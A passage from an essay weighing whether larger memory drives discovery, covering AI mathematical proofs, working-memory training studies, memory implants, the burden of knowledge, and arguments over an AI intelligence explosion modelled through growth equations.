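Here β is the highest probability that any plausible new guess is true, and calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. The researchers then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA. Models whose training data had more monofacts made more discoveries. A discovery was a correct answer that scientists had found only after the model's training data ended. The variety of the training data couldn't explain this result.

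The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Monofacts had a weaker effect when the researchers repeatedly trained models on the same data, which made the models' probabilities less accurate. So having many different facts may help a model, while repeated training on the same ones hinders it. Karpathy is probably right that models rely too heavily on familiar physics. But a model without most of its knowledge might never have thought to apply algebraic number theory to a problem about points on a plane, and looking things up would help only if it knew what to look for.

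### What can machines tell us about people?

AI proofs show that a machine can produce new mathematical ideas after learning mostly from existing text. They don't show how people produce such ideas, just as aeroplanes showed that heavy objects can fly but not how birds do it. The proofs count against the view that forming concepts takes something no computer could have. They don't quite refute the strong insight view, that memory and matching alone are not enough, because these systems also search for hours and check their work.

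People may find useful connections differently from AI systems, partly because they learn from much less. A person who takes in 20,000 words a day encounters about 146 million words in 20 years, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A machine with that much experience may recognise a useful connection that a person has to work out. This is also why a model could outperform every mathematician and still rate poorly on Chollet's definition of intelligence, which gives less credit for skills that took more experience to learn. Melanie Mitchell, who helped to write Copycat, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI systems don't think or reason as humans do.

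Still, machines are useful for testing theories about people, because researchers can change a machine's memory and run it again. Nobody can find out whether Einstein would have discovered relativity without reading Hume, but researchers could remove every paper on the Hadamard code from a model's training data and see whether the model still proved the Unique Games Conjecture. If it did, that would be good evidence that it hadn't needed the precedent. No one has reported trying this with a major discovery.

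### From mathematics to new physics

AI systems have become very good at physics problems that someone else has set. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article, describes 50 unpublished problems that would each take an expert about a day. The best system, from OpenAI, got 49 right. When its answers differed from the experts', the experts repeatedly found small mistakes in their own. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports a similar finding from Yale, where physicists checked 250 supposedly wrong AI answers and found only 12 real physics errors.

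None of this has yet produced a new theory on the scale of relativity. Shalyt and colleagues sorted discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. In July 2026 they listed AI examples of the first two but put a question mark under frameworks. They think AI systems lack the ability to pose the right question.

That would explain why AI systems succeeded in mathematics first. Erdős, Riemann and the computer scientist Subhash Khot, who proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, had already posed the questions. A program such as Lean can also check each step of an attempted proof, whereas nobody could have checked Einstein's redefinition of time that way. Zahavy expected language models to cope with deduction but not with coming up with new axioms, and the results so far mostly fit this. But he may have underestimated how much invention a proof can take. A finished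 proof is pure deduction, but finding it can require inventing a new code, and the steps of the proof don't explain how to do that.

The sociologist Harry Collins makes a broader objection in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries when the rules are fixed or the data is clean, but he thinks scientists also have to agree on what counts as data, and a community has to invent new language for what it finds. Moshkovitz and her colleagues did have to work out how to describe the new code to others. But a machine had already produced the code, so the lack of a shared language didn't prevent the discovery, even if it delayed people's understanding of it.

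The need for experiments is a harder obstacle to overcome. Marcela Carena, who runs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told the *Times* that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. An AI system might propose a hundred consistent theories of quantum gravity, but their predictions may differ only at energies far beyond the reach of any particle accelerator. In that case, even if one of the theories were correct, it could take decades for anybody to find out which.

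## What has happened when human memory was extended?

People have tried to extend human memory with exercises, drugs, implants and written records, although researchers can't double a person's memory and test them again, as they can with a machine. If the memory view is right, the methods that work should also make people better at solving problems. On the insight view, extra facts should help less than a larger working memory.

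### Training working memory

In a task called the dual n-back, you hear a series of letters while a square jumps around a screen. You have to say whether each letter, and each position of the square, matches the one *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, R, K, the third and fifth letters are matches. The program raises *n* as you improve.

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, had adults practise a working-memory task for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They reported that the training raised fluid intelligence, and that people who trained for more days gained more. Many psychologists had thought that adults' fluid intelligence was largely fixed.

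Practising a task can improve performance on similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer, or on very different ones, which they call far transfer. If people who practise the dual n-back get better at repeating lists of digits, that is near transfer. Only far transfer, such as getting better at reasoning puzzles or arithmetic, would suggest that the training had made them more intelligent.

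Critics doubted that Jaeggi and colleagues had found far transfer. Moody (2009), in *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?*, pointed out that three of the four trained groups took a test of 29 puzzles that get steadily harder. The test normally lasts 45 minutes, but Jaeggi and colleagues allowed only 10 (20 for one group, as other researchers later learned). Most people answered fewer than 14 puzzles, so they never reached the hard ones. Each puzzle was also a grid of 15 cells, and the training had included remembering positions on a grid. The fourth group took a different reasoning test and hardly improved.

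Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, add that some of the groups had only seven or eight people, and that the control groups did no training. People who have spent weeks on a brain-training program may expect to do better on the final test and try harder. To rule this out, researchers need a treated control group, which does something equally demanding that shouldn't affect working memory.

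Redick and colleagues had one group practise an n-back task and a control group practise visual search. After 20 sessions both groups had improved at their own task, but the n-back group had gained nothing on 17 tests of reasoning, memory and other abilities. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports a similar result with a control group that practised tracking objects.

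Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Leaving out a correction for small samples, researchers usually measure the effect of training as

g = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) ÷ standard deviation of scores

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so an effect size (*g*) of 0.1 would equal 1.5 IQ points. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives the main averages from the 2016 analysis.

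| Test after training | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Tasks like the practised one | about 0.8 |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 |
| Tests of other abilities | under 0.1 |

For adults' nonverbal ability, the average effect was 0.20 in comparisons with untreated control groups and 0.10 in comparisons with treated ones. Even the smaller effect is doubtful, because the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group, according to *Working memory training in healthy young adults*. In four of those five studies, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and nobody has explained why practising some other task would make people worse at reasoning. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory didn't have larger gains in other abilities, as they should if one caused the other.

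*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis of 55 studies with 3,492 participants, is slightly more favourable. Training on tasks like the n-back, in which people keep updating what they hold in memory, had an average effect of 0.12 on abilities beyond working memory, compared with 0.008 for training on simply remembering lists. But the analysis didn't require studies to have treated control groups, so people's expectations could account for much of the 0.12.

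These results are surprising at first because working memory and reasoning are closely related. One explanation is that training teaches people tricks without enlarging their working memory. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating digits for about 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered the digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

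If n-back training works in a similar way, the experiments don't show what a larger working memory would do. The same problem affects *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, which reports that after training, people improved at working-memory tasks but not at analogies. That is discouraging for anyone who hoped such training would help people have insights, but the gains may have been too specific to help with anything else.

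### Genes and drugs

In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and others genetically altered mice to make more of a protein called NR2B. This protein forms part of a receptor that helps strengthen the connection between two neurons when both are active at about the same time. The researchers named the mice "Doogie" after a teenage doctor in an American television series.

The Doogie mice were better than ordinary mice at recognising objects they had seen up to three days earlier, and they learned more quickly to find a hidden platform in a pool. They also stopped fearing a chamber sooner once the electric shocks there had ended, so they were better at learning that things had changed as well as at remembering. But in 2001 other researchers found that such mice were more sensitive to lasting pain. Nobody has tried the same change in people, and these tests did not measure the ability to form scientific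 concepts.

Drugs have improved memory less. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, an August 2026 review, notes that no drug has yet restored lost memory. In 2020, Carl Roberts and others found that the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) moderately improved recall in healthy adults, while modafinil helped only slightly.

Better recall or concentration may not lead to better solutions. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and others gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit could hold. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well.

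### Memory implants

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used such electrodes to try to improve patients' memories. Their method went like this:

1. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus while a patient looked at images and tried to remember them.
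2. From the trials the patient got right, a computer model learned how activity in one part of the hippocampus leads to activity in the next.
3. When the patient looked at a new image, the researchers stimulated the second part with the pattern that the model predicted.

Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the tests that eight patients took. In one, they saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and after a short delay had to pick it out from four or five images. Their performance improved by 37 per cent. In the other, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and their performance improved by 35 per cent. These are relative gains, so a patient who would normally recognise 40 photographs out of 100 would recognise 54.

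A later experiment by Hampson's group, which used fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of image, was less encouraging. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features and categories* (2024) reports that stimulation significantly changed performance in only 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and image category, and that about a third of those changes were for the worse.

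The timing of stimulation seems to matter. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 50 people with epilepsy who tried to remember lists of words. In some sessions, a computer stimulated the left temporal lobe whenever brain activity suggested that the person was failing to store a word. This improved recall by 12.4 per cent on average, whereas stimulation at random moments had no reliable effect.

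People who normally recalled less than 30 per cent of the words improved by 21.5 per cent, and the others showed no reliable gain. The technique probably does help people with poor memories most, so it looks more like a repair than an extension. Luck could explain part of the pattern, since anyone who happens to do badly without stimulation will probably do better next time, but random stimulation should then have produced the same pattern, and it didn't.

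Nia Therapeutics is developing a permanent implant of this kind for adults with lasting memory loss after a brain injury. The company says the implant reads activity from four brain regions and stimulates one of them. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration designated it a breakthrough device, which speeds up review but isn't approval to sell it. The company was then still planning its first human trial of the implant, according to Law (2026) in *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light*. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory".

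The researchers in these trials measured how well small groups of patients recognised images or recalled words. None of the trials tested whether people reasoned better or made more discoveries.

### Does a library count as memory?

Writing has extended human memory far more than any drug or implant. It lets people keep much more knowledge than anyone could memorise. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who worried, with some reason, that writing would make people forgetful because they would rely on marks instead of remembering.

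Printing made it easier to compare what different people had written. In 1563 the 16-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter pass close to Saturn and looked up the predicted date in printed tables. Those based on Ptolemy's system were wrong by about a month, and those based on Copernicus's by several days. Tycho later spent decades making the more accurate observations that Kepler used. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing gave astronomers like Tycho rival tables, which few people had owned before. If she is right, external storage contributed to Kepler's discovery without improving anyone's recall.

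Search engines make stored facts much quicker to find, and people seem to remember less when they expect a computer to store the information for them. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and others had people type trivia into a computer. Those who thought the computer would save the trivia remembered less of it than those who thought the computer would erase it. But forgetting can be useful. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people learned a list of words better if they had saved an earlier list.

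The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They thought he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because he relies on the notebook just as other people rely on their memories.

That is plausible for an address, because Otto knows what he needs to look up. But the memory view depends on recognition, and neither a notebook nor an ordinary search engine can remind someone of a similar case unprompted. The articles on fish oil and Raynaud's disease that Swanson linked were already in libraries, but they were no use to a doctor who had no reason to look them up together. External storage therefore counts as memory in the sense of a lasting store, but it doesn't give people more cases to recognise.

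Software can make up for some of the limits of human memory. In 1996 Bradley Rhodes and Thad Starner described the Remembrance Agent, a program that watched what its user was typing and continually displayed related notes and old emails. A good enough version might have shown an article on fish oil to a doctor who was writing about thick blood.

### Choosing what to remember

Another approach is to help people memorize more facts. Spaced repetition programs such as Anki show you a question, and each time you answer it correctly, they wait longer before showing it again. If the wait starts at one day and doubles each time, the thirteenth review comes more than 22 years after you first learned the fact.

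The physicist Michael Nielsen has used Anki to learn thousands of facts, and he says it "makes memory a choice" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *spaced repetition & Darwin's golden rule*, 2018). In his 2018 essay *Augmenting Long-term Memory*, he argues that memory is central to problem solving and creativity. He used Anki to study AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, before writing an article about it.

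Nielsen's argument fits what psychologists know about chunks, since someone who knows an equation's symbols well can treat the equation as one or two items. So spaced repetition may free up working memory better than the n-back does, at least for a particular subject. But Nielsen was also reading research papers closely, so we can't tell how much of his understanding came from Anki. He also warns that memorising facts doesn't by itself teach you how to use them.

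### The burden of knowledge

Newton wrote that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. The economist Benjamin Jones points out that "one must first climb up their backs". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to spend longer learning or specialise more narrowly, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2008) looked for signs of that burden in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He took inventors' dates of birth from a public website, which had a match for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and the matched inventors weren't a random sample.

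| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average number of inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Age at first invention | Up by 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field between patents | Down by about 6 per cent per decade |

Jones estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their lone inventors were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

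In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones reported a similar trend among Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors, whose average age when they did their best-known work rose by six years over the twentieth century. They started later and didn't stay productive for longer to make up for it.

This is the best evidence that discovery today is limited by memory and by the time it takes to learn. If scientists could learn what they need in half the time, they would have more years left for research, and more of them could master two subjects and notice connections between the two.

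One objection is that institutions also make people start later, because universities have added years of training and young scientists have to compete for scarce jobs and money. The average age at which researchers won their first major grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from about 36 in 1980 to about 42 in 2008, but this doesn't show that they needed six more years to learn biology. Teams may also have grown because communication became cheaper or researchers became more willing to share credit.

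One of Jones's own findings supports this objection. In 31 of 36 fields, inventors were about 29 at their first invention, whether they worked on furniture or nuclear technology. If the amount to learn determined when people started, nuclear inventors should have started later. Jones replies that people choose careers partly by how well they pay for the time spent in education. Nobody would enter a field that took ten extra years to learn unless it paid much better, so people in fields with more to learn study for about as long as everyone else but learn a narrower subject. That may be true, but people might also start at the same age if most degrees take about the same time.

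The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some areas, and much of their work suddenly became available in the West. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found in 2016 that the size of research teams then increased more in those areas than in the rest of mathematics. Universities and funding rules were much the same across mathematics, so they can't easily explain the difference. The burden of knowledge is probably real, though institutions may account for much of the rise in age.

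A larger memory wouldn't necessarily remove the burden, because Jones's theory assumes that people absorb information at a limited rate. Someone with twice the storage would still need years to fill it. Faster learning or less forgetting would help more.

New concepts can also reduce how much people have to remember. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 63 known elements in a periodic table that grouped elements with similar properties. A student who knows how sodium reacts with water can make a good guess about potassium without memorising it separately. Mendeleev used the table to predict the properties of gallium before it was discovered.

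## Would a larger memory lead to an intelligence explosion?

Nobody has given a person a much larger memory, but anyone can add storage to a computer. If a larger memory made a machine more intelligent, the machine might help engineers build one with an even better memory, which could help them build the next. An intelligence explosion is a cycle like this that gets faster as it goes on.

### Good's argument

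The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
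3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, which designs one that is 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good needed the further premise that an increase in the intelligence of some systems leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The philosopher David Chalmers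 calls this the proportionality thesis.

Good didn't think a big memory would be enough. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and noted that a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. He was more impressed by how people find the right memory when they need it. He thought simulating human recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence, but that "the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory".

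Good did give association a large part in his machine. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and nobody has come across most of them. Yet you can tell that "ferry" goes with "fare" if you know that "bus" does. Good thought this was because the brain groups words that occur in similar contexts and forms a new unit for the group, such as "vehicle". This happens outside awareness, so the new abstraction feels like a flash of inspiration. He considered getting this process to work one of the most vital problems in designing the machine. So Good expected a memory to produce new concepts only if it could reorganise itself.

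### When does growth run away?

A simple equation shows what the missing premise has to provide. Let *I* be a machine's ability, and suppose that it improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^r

where *c* sets the pace and *r* measures how strongly a gain in ability speeds up further gains. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the relative growth rate, c × I^(r − 1). This increases with ability only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, ability grows by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is less than 1, ability still grows, but by a smaller and smaller percentage.

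The table shows the ability of a machine that starts at 1, with *c* set to 0.1 a year.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | – |

When *r* is 2, ability becomes infinite after ten years. No real machine could have infinite ability, so the equation must fail at some point, but the machine might have improved enormously by then.

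Exponential growth, where *r* is 1, can be too slow to count as an explosion. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He contrasts this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

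Thorstad also warns that growth of this kind may not last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

### What if only memory grows?

To see what memory might contribute, suppose that ability depends on memory, *M*, and on a power of insight, *S*:

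I = M^a × S^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the weight of memory. It should be close to 1 on the memory view and close to 0 on the insight view. If *a* is 0.5 and insight stays fixed, ability grows with the square root of memory, so a hundred times as much memory gives only ten times the ability.

Now suppose that the machine adds to its memory at a rate proportional to its ability, so that dM/dt = cI. Each 1 per cent increase in memory raises ability by half a per cent, which means that

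dI/dt = 0.5 × (I ÷ M) × cI = 0.5 × c × S

The last step uses I² = M × S, which holds when *a* is 0.5. Since *c* and *S* are fixed, ability rises by the same amount each year. If *c* is 0.1 and *S* is 1, that amount is 0.05, which is 5 per cent growth when ability is 1 but only half a per cent when it is 10. Ability would take 180 years to rise from 1 to 10.

For other values of *a*, the exponent *r* in the earlier equation is 2 − 1/a. It reaches 1 only if *a* is 1, which means that ability depends only on memory. So in this model, even the strong memory view implies steady exponential growth. An explosion would require the machine's rate of gathering memories to rise more than proportionally with its ability.

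The result depends heavily on the assumptions about insight. In each case below, memory and insight both start at 1, and memory grows a hundredfold.

| Assumption | Ability rises | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Insight is fixed and *a* is 0.5 | 10 times | Slows relative to its level |
| Insight improves as fast as memory | 100 times | Exponential |
| Insight improves as fast as memory, and ability is M × S | 10,000 times | Runs away (*r* = 1.5) |
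| Insight is fixed, and ability equals the smaller of *M* and *S* | Not at all | Stops |

The last row covers the possibility that extra memory is useless without more insight. A student who can't follow algebra, for example, gains little by memorising a second algebra textbook.

The model is only an illustration. Nobody has a unit for insight or has measured *a*, and one number can't capture everything a mind can do. But it shows that a larger memory could be very useful without causing an explosion.

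### More ideas make many more pairs

A square root may be too pessimistic, because people can combine the things they remember. Among *n* ideas there are

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, while a hundred thousand make about five billion. So a memory that holds a hundred times as many ideas contains ten thousand times as many possible combinations.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built an economic theory on this kind of growth. He treated new ideas as crosses between old ones, like the new varieties plant breeders get by crossing existing plants. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* mentions his example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments. Each success adds an idea that can be combined with the others. If a fixed share of all pairs proved useful every year, new ideas would arrive roughly in proportion to n², which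 is the case where *r* is 2 and growth runs away.

But somebody has to find the useful pairs. Weitzman concluded that possible ideas are plentiful, so growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn them into usable ones. Someone who spent one minute on each pair, for 2,000 hours a year, could check every pair from a thousand ideas in about four years, but a hundred thousand ideas would take more than 40,000 years.

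A computer can judge pairs much faster than that, but it may still have to wait for a test. If a filament is supposed to last 1,000 hours, an ordinary test takes about six weeks. Engineers can shorten the test by raising the voltage, but only if they understand how voltage affects a filament's life. The same understanding helps them decide which materials aren't worth testing. So although the number of pairs is a good argument for a large memory, rejecting most of them at a glance would require something closer to insight.

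### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Researchers may also use up the easiest ideas first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, which leaves the fish that are harder to catch. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one.

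Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found the same trend in many industries. They treat economic growth as

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

One example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

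Research productivity has fallen across the whole US economy, which suggests that opening new fields has not made up for running out of easy ideas in old ones. According to the 2017 version of the paper, research effort had gone up 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by nearly half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

A machine that does research on itself has an advantage over an economy, because its capacity for research grows as it improves. This makes these numbers less discouraging for an intelligence explosion than they look. Between 1971 and 2014, chips became about three million times as dense, while the research effort needed to maintain the pace rose only 18-fold. If research had grown as fast as chip density, progress would have accelerated sharply, and *r* in the earlier equation would have been about 1.8.

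For the US economy as a whole, the same study gives an *r* well below 1, because productivity only roughly tripled over the period while research grew 23-fold. The figure for chips is well above 1. Neither applies directly to AI, since a machine with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily do twice as much research.

### How much does a better mind improve itself?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks the main question is how much a mind gains by using its improvements to improve itself further. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Engineers use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Some of its neutrons emerged only after a delay, and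 if all of them had emerged immediately, a reactor with the same *k* would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for minds. If the metaphorical *k* is below 1, improvement fizzles out. For example, if a million units of work bring a gain of six, the logarithm of a million, then adding those six units to the original million brings almost no further gain. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who hasn't confirmed that the account is fair. If *k* is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

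Yudkowsky bases part of his argument for high returns on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve. Since then people have invented farming, science and computers, but they couldn't use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and software.

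He admits that the comparison between species is very oversimplified. The inventions he lists are also good evidence that accumulated knowledge matters. People 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like Newton's, but none of them could have worked out the law of gravity without the mathematics and astronomy that came later.

### One powerful method or many pieces of knowledge?

Hanson thinks accumulated knowledge accounts for most of intelligence. When he and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008, he argued that a capable mind needs many useful pieces, which people discover gradually and in different places. He later compared minds to cities. A city works well because millions of details fit together, and nobody expects one brilliant theory of cities to let a small town overtake the rest of the world. If minds are like this, a single machine is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone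 else.

The program Eurisko is a good example for Hanson's side. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote it around 1980 to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for discovering rules. With Lenat's help, it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space war game in 1981, and it won again the next year under changed rules. But it soon stopped improving itself. Lenat decided that it contained too little knowledge about the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Hanson praised the project in the debate.

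Cyc gave Lenat's view much less support. Its staff spent decades entering millions of facts and rules, but it never acquired anything like a person's general ability. Language models that learned from ordinary text eventually overtook it. Lenat may have been right that Eurisko needed more knowledge, but adding knowledge wasn't enough without a good way to learn from it and use it.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A fairly simple method had outdone thousands of years of human experience. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task, and that a general mind needs many more tools. AlphaGo Zero also didn't redesign itself, and its improvement levelled off.

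Language models partly fit both positions. The basic method behind them is simple, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they became useful only by learning from an enormous amount of text in which people had recorded what they knew.

### Can a mind improve faster than its surroundings?

In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A child who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't discover calculus, however good her brain was. People also keep much of their problem-solving ability in books, tools and institutions, so improving one brain would help only until something else became the obstacle. He added that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better instruments. Yet he said it advances at a fairly steady pace, even though the number of scientists is growing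 rapidly.

Yudkowsky replied that brains matter too. A chimpanzee in a human home is surrounded by books and tools but doesn't learn to do physics. Chollet's comparison with science also leaves out the change that supporters of an explosion expect to matter most, which is making the researchers themselves more intelligent. Scientists haven't yet been able to do that, although they have improved tools such as telescopes.

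Thorstad puts the point about obstacles more precisely. If a machine can speed up nine tenths of a process by a factor of *s* but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

When *s* is 100, this is about 9.2. Even when *s* is a million, it is still just under 10.

However, people sometimes find a way round a slow step. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory. DeepMind's program AlphaFold can now predict many of these shapes in minutes, so biologists can often skip the laboratory work. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had worked out the slow way over about half a century. A machine that needed a similar shortcut in a new field might have to wait for somebody to collect the data.

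Thorstad's other main objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that an explosion will happen, but a weaker reason to rule one out, because estimates of *r* from chips and from the whole economy differ so much.

### What the memory and insight views imply

If intelligence is mainly knowledge, a larger memory may not lead to an intelligence explosion. A machine can store far more than a brain, but it can't store observations that nobody has made. Saturn takes about 29 years to go round the Sun, and a larger memory wouldn't have let Tycho Brahe watch a complete orbit any sooner. A machine that has already read everything may likewise have to wait for events to happen before it can learn from them.

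That limit is much weaker in subjects where a machine can produce its own experience. AlphaGo Zero did this with Go, and a model can do it in mathematics when a program checks its proofs. Software may be another, because a computer can often run and test a new program within seconds. This matters for self-improvement because AI systems consist largely of software. But testing a single idea can take weeks if researchers have to train a large new model to do it.

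The insight view doesn't rule out an explosion either. If people form concepts by some process in the brain, a machine might be able to do the same. Some concepts also make others easier to find. Multiplying 47 by 28 is much easier in modern numerals than in Roman ones, and modern numerals also made it much easier to develop new methods of calculation. A machine that invented equally useful ways of representing its own design problems might improve quickly without storing much more information.

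Deutsch accepts that machines could form concepts but doubts for a different reason that they would leave people far behind. If a human mind can in principle understand anything, a machine could think faster and remember more but couldn't have a fundamentally more powerful kind of mind. In practice, though, a machine that did a year's worth of human thinking in a day could get very far ahead, even if people were capable of understanding everything it understood.

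### Machines that keep learning

A machine has to remember its discoveries to build on them. Language models usually stop adding to the knowledge in their parameters when training ends, and then rely on notes and the text in their context window. Further training can teach them new facts but may also erase old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number, then taught it to add two, and it rapidly forgot how to add one.

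Jessy Lin and others tested a partial solution in 2025. They taught language models new facts and then measured how well the models still answered questions about other things. Scores on those questions fell by 89 per cent when the researchers adjusted all the parameters, but by only 11 per cent when they changed just a few memory slots closely connected with the new facts. The models learned just as much either way.

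Notes can help without any further training. Also in 2025, Mirac Suzgun and others let models keep a "cheatsheet" of useful methods while they worked through a series of problems. On puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10 per cent to 99 per cent with the cheatsheet, because it wrote a short program to find the answers, then saved and reused the program. Smaller models gained much less, since they rarely found a good method to save. That looks a lot like the case in the model where extra memory is of little use without more insight.

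AI systems have also begun to improve the technology they run on. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system based on its Gemini models, had found a way to make one important part of Gemini's training run 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. OpenAI has since produced an improved algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers, the kind of calculation that takes up most of a language model's computing. This could help future models, but the earlier algorithms that were fastest in theory were far too slow for tables of any practical size.

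AI has also begun to speed up programmers, though early tools sometimes slowed them down. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI. The estimate was uncertain, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because some programmers had avoided tasks they might have to do without AI.

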